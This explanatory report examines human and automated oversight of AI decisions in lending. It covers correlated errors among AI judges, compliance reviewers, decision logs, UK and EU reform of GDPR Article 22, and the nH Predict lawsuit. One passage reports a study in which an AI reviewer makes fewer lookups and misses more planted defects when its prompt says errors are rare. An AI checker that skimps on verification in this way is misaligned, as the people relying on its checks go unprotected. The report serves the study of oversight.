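Researchers have measured shared errors mainly by giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily be better at catching each other's errors.

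Adding more checkers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. In the main test of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

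**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)**

The panel of nine models was worth only 2.18 independent votes because the models' errors were correlated (ρ = 0.391). The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous enough to divide people too, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes just a minority view. Still, a lender that bought eight more checkers would get little new evidence from their frequent agreement.

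Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two AI answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At an error rate of about 8%, that means when one model was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time. If the lender's checker missed 60% of the first system's errors, 480 a day would get past it.

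Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make good models look more alike than they are. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the correlation. But buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem, because errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

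Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker that wrongly flagged 34% of the lender's correct decisions would produce more than 13,000 false alarms a day, and the lender would need about 190 people to read them.

Reviewing an AI system's decisions with a different type of software may not catch its errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one judge of that kind.

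For a lender, the most worrying finding may be that AI systems make similar errors in their predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These were older models and the questions weren't about loans. But if two systems estimate an applicant's risk of default from the same file, the second estimate may add very little.

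Hossain et al. and Kim et al. both recommend testing AI judges against examples with trusted answers. The lender would have to do this with its own two systems and cases, since none of these correlations comes from credit decisions.

### Automated reviewers in compliance work

Automated reviewers sometimes do better than people. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 66 law students checked debt cases against seven legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant by itself was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven. For example, it was right in 87% of cases about whether the creditor had proved the last payment date and sued in time, compared with 78% for the unaided students. Students who used the assistant were the most accurate on six requirements. On the seventh, whether the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint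 claimed, they scored 91% and the assistant alone scored 93%.

The students had up to ten minutes per case, while staff at the Los Angeles court have about four. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had granted every one, including six in which the researchers found defects that should have prevented a judgment. An automated check that caught any of those six would have improved on the court's review of them. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

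But most of the cases met most of the requirements, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a reviewer catches defects. Only six of the evaluations involved a defect in the chain of title (the record of who had owned the debt), and students with the assistant caught three.

Results are similar for office paperwork. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications and concluded that 76% needed no human intervention. That figure includes checks with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit. Staff would save a lot of work if they knew beforehand which checks were in the other 24%, but the researchers identified those by evaluating the results.

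In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), AI models audited the files that automate software builds against a compliance checklist. One small model reached 90% agreement, but a person or system still had to settle the answer for 35% of the criteria. The models handled fixed structural rules better than questions that depended on context, such as whether a program had more permissions than it needed.

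AI reviewers do much worse at noticing missing content. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell AI agents how to behave. Experts had validated 1,912 concerns that human reviewers raised about 446 proposed changes. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes and all the surrounding files, raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for valid concerns that the humans had overlooked. Even so, the two groups commented on different things. Formatting accounted for 19% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of the humans', while missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI reviewers' and 24.6% of the humans'.

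Legal reasoning was also difficult to grade, at least for an older model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI-written answers to the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. Although it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave higher marks than the official committee and missed many of the weaknesses the committee found.

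An automated reviewer may also skip checks to save effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written drafts with planted defects and limited how many facts it could look up. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The test used only 25 defective drafts at each level, but the share caught clearly rose with the number of lookups.

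When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it checked less if its prompt said errors were rare. A prompt that put the error rate at 3% led it to make about seven fewer lookups and raised the share of errors it missed by 17.5 percentage points. Telling it to treat claims about the track record as unverified did not help.

The prompt also assigned three minutes to each lookup and ten hours to each missed error. With those figures, checking every line is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts are defective, and the lender's error rate is 2%. A lender that considered only its own interests could therefore configure a checker to skip most of the work. To protect applicants, it would also have to count the harm a wrongful refusal does to the applicant.

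### What a log has to contain

Suppose an applicant sues and the lender produces its log. The log shows that the first system refused the loan at 14:02:07, the checker cleared the refusal a second later, and the letter went out at 14:02:10. The log is complete and unaltered, but it doesn't show whether a person could have stopped the letter.

Janssen (2026) explains why in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, arguing that a record can settle a factual question of this kind only if it connects the recorded events to the relevant legal category and contains the relationship on which the answer depends. To show whether a human could intervene, the record must connect the decision to a person's authority at that moment and the time the person had to use it. A bare list of events may satisfy part of the AI Act's separate logging duty in Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of oversight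 under Article 14.

For each decision, the lender's log would therefore need to include:

- who was on duty and had authority to change or stop the decision;
- when that person could first see it, and when it became irreversible;
- what the screen showed, including the checker's result and any confidence score;
- which versions of both systems were running;
- what the person did, and why.

For the second item, the log has to include the length of the queue as well as the time allowed for review. Suppose the lender holds flagged refusals for 24 hours, but one reviewer has 300 flags waiting. At six minutes each, the reviewer needs 30 hours to get through them. Without the queue length, the log would show a 24-hour opportunity to review every refusal, including those the reviewer couldn't have reached in time.

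Janssen claims only that such information is necessary. Someone can fill in a well-designed record falsely, and a person with plenty of time can still decide badly. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three groups of experts try to answer the same legal questions from records with different amounts of information, but has not reported results. A court can also hear witnesses or look at staff rosters, so a gap in the log doesn't necessarily lose the case, but it is risky. Uber had written procedures for its two reviewers in Kraków, and in 2023 it still couldn't show a Dutch court what influence the reviewers had.

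Some of this evidence is lost if nobody saves it at the time. In the *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* discussion, one participant pointed out that no later document can reconstruct what a clinician saw or whether a decision was still reversible. Another said that monitoring software can confirm that a review step happened, but can't supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them. The person who started the discussion has since promoted a trademarked framework for such records, so some of the enthusiasm for them may be commercial.

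AI agents make this harder because their behaviour can change while they are in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace those changes. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of what the agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

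Longer records don't necessarily make automated reviewers better. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) required two small models to copy an extra figure into their reviews of 288 planning problems. One model's count of exactly correct answers rose from 24 to 34, and the other's fell from 23 to 17.

People also have to read the decision logs. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests recording and analysing every override and auditing a set share of the logs, such as 10%. For the lender, 10% would be 4,000 logs a day. At six minutes per log, it would need 57 reviewers, nearly three times as many as it has.

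A good log can also hurt the lender. When the checker clears a refusal, the log shows that a trained person could have stepped in, but it also shows that nobody opened the file, which an applicant relying on Article 22 would want to prove.

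## Changing the law and moving review to after the decision

If a lender's records show that nobody opened an applicant's file before the refusal went out, the lender has broken Article 22 of the GDPR, unless one of the article's exceptions applies. Legislators can respond by rewriting the article to let machines make more decisions alone, with a human reviewing a decision afterward if the person affected asks. The UK made this change in February 2026. The European Commission proposed a more limited version for the EU, and the member states have since cut it back.

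### What the UK now allows

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Under the old article, a British lender needed one of the three exceptions that still apply in the EU: contract, law or consent. The new articles drop that list for most decisions, so the lender no longer has to show that a machine must make the decision. It still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but it can now rely on its "legitimate interests", the basis that businesses use for much of their ordinary work.

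Article 22A limits the new rules to decisions that are solely automated and "significant", which means much the same as the threshold in the EU's Article 22. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement any further, so the ICO's view that a manager has to be involved in each decision about each candidate matters a lot.

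Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, which also includes trade union membership. A machine may make a significant decision alone based on such data if the person has given explicit consent. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

The rule applies even if the decision rests only partly on sensitive data. A lender whose software reads bank statements will see payments to unions, churches and clinics, and an applicant could argue that these payments influenced the score. The lender would have to keep them out of the calculation or meet the stricter conditions.

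Article 22B also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests". This new lawful basis covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, and organisations that use it don't have to weigh their interests against the individual's.

In return for the wider permission, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that a machine makes alone. The controller must:

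- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention;
- let the person contest it.

The British text is broader here than the EU's, which guarantees the last three only when a controller relies on contract or consent. But Article 22C doesn't set a deadline for the human review or a minimum number of staff to do it.

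Article 22D lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions have a similarly significant effect. A minister could use this power to rule that a five-second confirmation never counts as meaningful involvement, or that some fairly minimal form of checking does.

The reform removes much of the reason to employ a nominal reviewer. A British employer gains little by having a recruiter click through 480 rejections, because in most cases it can now lawfully automate them openly, as long as it provides the safeguards. Employers still have an incentive to use a nominal reviewer where sensitive data is involved.

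Critics of the reform, including the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, objected that it removes a protection people had by default. Under the old rule, the lender had to justify automation before it began, whereas now the applicant has to notice the decision, suspect it was wrong and ask for a human to review it.

### What the Commission proposed for the EU

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. It would have changed Article 22 in two ways.

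The first change was to the article's opening, which now gives a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission's version said that serious decisions "may be" solely automated, but only in the same three cases. *Beyond Simplification*, a paper by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, describes this as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, likewise objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban.

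A rule that forbids a type of decision except in three cases allows the same decisions as a rule that permits it only in those cases. The wording could still matter, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in SCHUFA.

The second, more substantive change concerned the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract. The Commission wanted it to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", words that appear in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft that builds on the Commission's text. An applicant's lawyer could then no longer argue that the lender doesn't need automation because people can read the files. The lender would only have to show that it needed to make a credit decision before offering a loan, which is hard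 to dispute.

EDRi expects that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention would risk becoming a formality. The prediction about credit seems sound, since a lender that can lawfully automate every refusal has little reason to pay people to check refusals before they are issued. Whether later review becomes a formality depends on how many people ask for it and how many reviewers are available.

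Opponents of a strict reading argue that it makes the exception almost unusable. Given enough staff, people could make nearly any decision that software makes, apart from those that have to happen within seconds. If the possibility of a human decision defeats necessity, few lenders or employers could use an exception that the legislature wrote for them. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the proposed change the most useful of the package's clarifications to Article 22. He speaks for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that supported much of the Commission's package.

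### What the member states did with it

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, works from drafts written by the country holding its six-month presidency. Cyprus circulated the first draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. It deleted the whole amendment to Article 22 and recital 38, which explained the amendment. The EDRi network welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and urged negotiators to reject any attempt to reopen the issue.

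They reopened it within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April explaining the second draft, set out a compromise "demanded by several delegations". It kept the prohibition with limited exemptions but restored recital 38, with the explanation that a contract-based decision can be necessary even if software isn't the only way to make it. The draft of 21 May took the same approach.

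The Council removed the Commission's permission from Article 22 and moved its looser test of necessity into recital 38. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. A lender sued over an automated refusal could cite the recital, and the applicant could answer that "necessary" in the article still means what data protection authorities have long taken it to mean. A judge might well side with the lender, because the recital addresses the point in dispute.

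Barczentewicz regrets that the clarification "now appears only in Recital 38", although he concedes that the enforcing authorities' attitude may matter more in practice than its placement. He also objects that the Council would task the European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body, with specifying criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. This objection is weaker, because Article 70 of the GDPR has given the Board that task since 2018.

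Businesses have complained more generally. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, says in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

| | EU law now | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission in the same three cases | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission for most decisions |
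| Does it matter that a person could decide instead? | Yes, as the authorities read "necessary" | No, according to the article | No, according to a recital | No, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| Human intervention on request | Guaranteed for contract and consent | The same | The same | Guaranteed for every significant solely automated decision |

### Where the proposal stands

Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states' ambassadors failed to agree on a negotiating position on 7 October 2026, but agreed on one two weeks later. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). The public argument was mostly about cookies, trade secrets and AI training. Article 22 had gone through more rounds of drafting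 since May, so its details may have changed.

White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes Irish minister Thomas Byrne promising that the package would reduce compliance costs while keeping to established policy goals. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. By then Ireland's presidency will be over and Lithuania will lead for the member states.

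Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for the package. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party leads for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats, who has been openly sceptical of the package, leads for the civil liberties committee. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb graded them in its *Ranking*, and Rijo reports that it rated 248 of the European People's Party's amendments as weakening privacy. Judging by that count, which is a campaign group's own assessment, Parliament could still restore some of what the Council removed. The present Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree.

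### Nine reviewers or 429

Under the British rules, or under a looser contract exception in the EU, the lender could let its software refuse people and review only the cases in which someone objects. Suppose it refuses one in ten of its 40,000 daily applicants, or 4,000 people. An objection takes longer to handle than a first check, because the reviewer has to read what the applicant wrote and look at any new documents. At 45 minutes each and seven working hours (420 minutes) a day:

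**Reviewers needed = 4,000 × share who object × 45 / 420**

| Share who object | Objections a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 60 | 9 |
| 5% | 200 | 150 | 22 |
| 20% | 800 | 600 | 86 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 429 |

If 2% of refused applicants object, the lender's 20 reviewers are more than enough. They can keep up until about 4.7% object. At 10%, the backlog would grow by about 213 cases a day. After 20 working days, a new objection would have about 4,270 others ahead of it and would wait 23 working days for review.

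Spending six minutes reading each of the 4,000 refusals before they went out would take 58 reviewers. If more than about 13% of people objected, the lender would need more staff than that to review their cases afterwards, although each review would be much more thorough.

Objecting takes effort, which is partly why few people do it. They have to understand the letter, find the right address, explain what went wrong and perhaps admit to a stranger that they have debts. Software can do most of this in a few seconds. In the United States, services such as Fight Health Insurance already use AI to draft appeals against insurers' denials. If a consumer group offered a similar tool to people refused a loan, or if borrowers' own AI assistants objected by default, the lender could need all 429 reviewers.

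With only 20 reviewers, it would fall behind almost at once. Article 12 of the GDPR gives a controller one month to respond to a request, and up to two more if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary. In those three months, the 20 reviewers could handle fewer than three days' worth of objections.

The lender might try to reject the requests under Article 12(5), which lets it refuse those that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Council's May draft would add requests made with a demonstrable "abusive intention". In EDRi's view, even the Council's first version of that ground would have affected how people use all their rights under Articles 15 to 22, including the right to human intervention. But the May draft's examples are people who file masses of near-identical requests to cause harm, or who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. One objection from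 each refused applicant doesn't seem to fit either example, even if software wrote all 4,000.

A flood of objections would also have benefits. Some would come from people who had good grounds but would never have written a letter. If 300 of them had been refused because of the same misread document, the lender could correct the fault and approve their loans together, and few would then insist on speaking to a human.

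#### How many mistakes it corrects

Review on request can run smoothly and still leave most errors in place. Suppose 2% of the refusals, or 80 a day, are wrong. The share that gets corrected is:

**Share of wrongful refusals corrected = a × d**

Here *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who object, and *d* is again the detection rate. If wrongly refused people object no more often than anyone else, fewer than two of the 80 object. If they are ten times as likely to object, 16 do. Careful reviewers who detect 90% of errors then correct about 14 of those 16 refusals and never see the 64 that drew no objection.

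A hurried reviewer who catches only 20% of errors before the letters go out would correct 16. Careful review on request would correct more only if at least 22% of wrongly refused people objected. The lender can't assume that many will, since the people most likely to give up may be those who can't understand the letter. Review on request also misses wrongly approved loans, because people given loans they can't afford seldom complain at the time.

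### Who appeals: the nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute about automated decisions and appeals is in American health insurance. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the public health insurance for older people. The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, based on a comparison with earlier patients.

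The families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override doctors and cut off payment, and pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. According to the complaint, one of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle, and the insurer stopped paying for his care after 19 days. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year, until he died.

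The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. Both figures became widely known. The families conclude from the second that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They also conclude that UnitedHealth kept using it because so few people would object.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal often includes medical records that the first decision-maker lacked. If nine in ten appealed denials are overturned, the rate could be far lower among denials that nobody appealed. In the lender's example, 16 of the 80 objections (20%) came from people who had been wrongly refused, while the error rate for all refusals was 2%.

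The 0.2% figure also looks too low for these plans. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed government data on Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions about whether to approve care in advance. In 2023, the insurers denied about 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of those. That is about 117 appeals and 96 reversals per 1,000 denials, compared with two appeals and about two reversals under the complaint's figures.

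KFF's data covers all kinds of care and all Medicare Advantage insurers and doesn't show which denials involved an algorithm, but it gives a better idea of what to expect from review on request. Most people who appealed got at least part of what they wanted, and about 2.8 million denials were never appealed. Cigna's internal estimate that 5% of patients would appeal falls between the two sources' figures.

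UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this type of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't establish that the algorithm caused the increase.

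In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims and let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether it had kept that promise. He also allowed the families to sue without first completing every stage of Medicare's appeals process. The case then moved into discovery, where each side must hand over evidence. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict was inaccurate or whether employees followed it too closely, so those remain allegations.

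Lokken's case also shows why a successful appeal may come too late. A refused borrower can often wait three weeks for an answer, but a patient who needs rehabilitation has to pay for it, go home or go without in the meantime. Tenants and benefit claimants face the same problem. Neither the British safeguards nor the EU proposal requires a controller to suspend a decision while someone reviews it.

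### Making the agency prove that review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, whose study of 41 oversight policies Crick cited, instead proposed making an institution justify a system before using it. He thinks that policies asking a reviewer to catch a bad system's mistakes also let the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for that system.

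His proposal has two stages. In the first, the agency must show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. In the second, the public can examine that justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval through a democratic process.

Suppose a benefits office wants software to recommend which claims to refuse, with an official confirming each one. Under Green's approach, the office would first have to explain why claims should depend on statistical predictions, then test its officials. If it promised a detection rate above 70% and planted 100 errors, the officials would need to catch at least 79 for the 95% confidence interval to lie above 70%. If they caught 75, the result would be inconclusive, and the office would have to improve its process or do without the software. At present, a system usually stays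 in use after an inconclusive result.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires part of this. Before first using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring, will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures. They will also have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. But they won't have to prove that the oversight works or get anyone's approval.

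The first of several objections to Green's proposal is that it holds software to a standard that existing decision-makers never had to meet. If overworked officials already wrongly refuse 8% of claims, and the software with weak review would wrongly refuse 4%, a failed oversight test could keep the worse process in place. Green's approach can deal with this if the agency is allowed to present the comparison, but then the approval may rest on the software's own merits, with the reviewer contributing very little.

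Approval could also become a formality. An agency that has already signed a contract with a supplier will write a favourable justification, and the councillors or members of the public who examine it may have neither the time nor the expertise to question it. The hurried reviewer has the same problem, but the people examining a justification have one system to consider instead of 4,000 refusals a day, so they could realistically spend several weeks on it.

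The proposal was also written for governments. Voters can expect a say in how a benefits office treats claimants, but it is less obvious who should approve a private lender's software. A regulator could do it, as the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has suggested for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Small lenders would struggle to afford the tests, and some might buy whatever product a larger competitor had got approved.

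Finally, a test shows only how the process works on the day of the test. The tenant-screening firm would have passed at the start, but its approval would have meant little two years later, when each reviewer had more than three times as many files. An approval would therefore need to set a maximum caseload and lapse if the agency exceeded it or substantially changed the software.
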